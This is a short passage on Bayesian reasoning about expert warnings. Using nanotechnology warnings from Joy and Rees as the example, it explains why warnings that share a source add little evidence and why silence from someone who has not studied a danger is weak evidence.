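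Additional warnings add much less evidence when they share a source. If two careful people reach their conclusions independently, their combined likelihood ratio is 100, and the probability rises from 5 to about 84 per cent. If the second person is repeating the first, the probability rises only to about 34 per cent, the same as with one warning. Joy and Rees were much closer to the second case because they relied on the advocates' technical work.

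The same rule applies when specialists say nothing. If the careful person has studied a danger and gives no warning, the probability falls from 5 per cent to about 2.7. But a chemist who has never read *Nanosystems* would probably say nothing whether or not the machines were dangerous, so his silence is hardly evidence.
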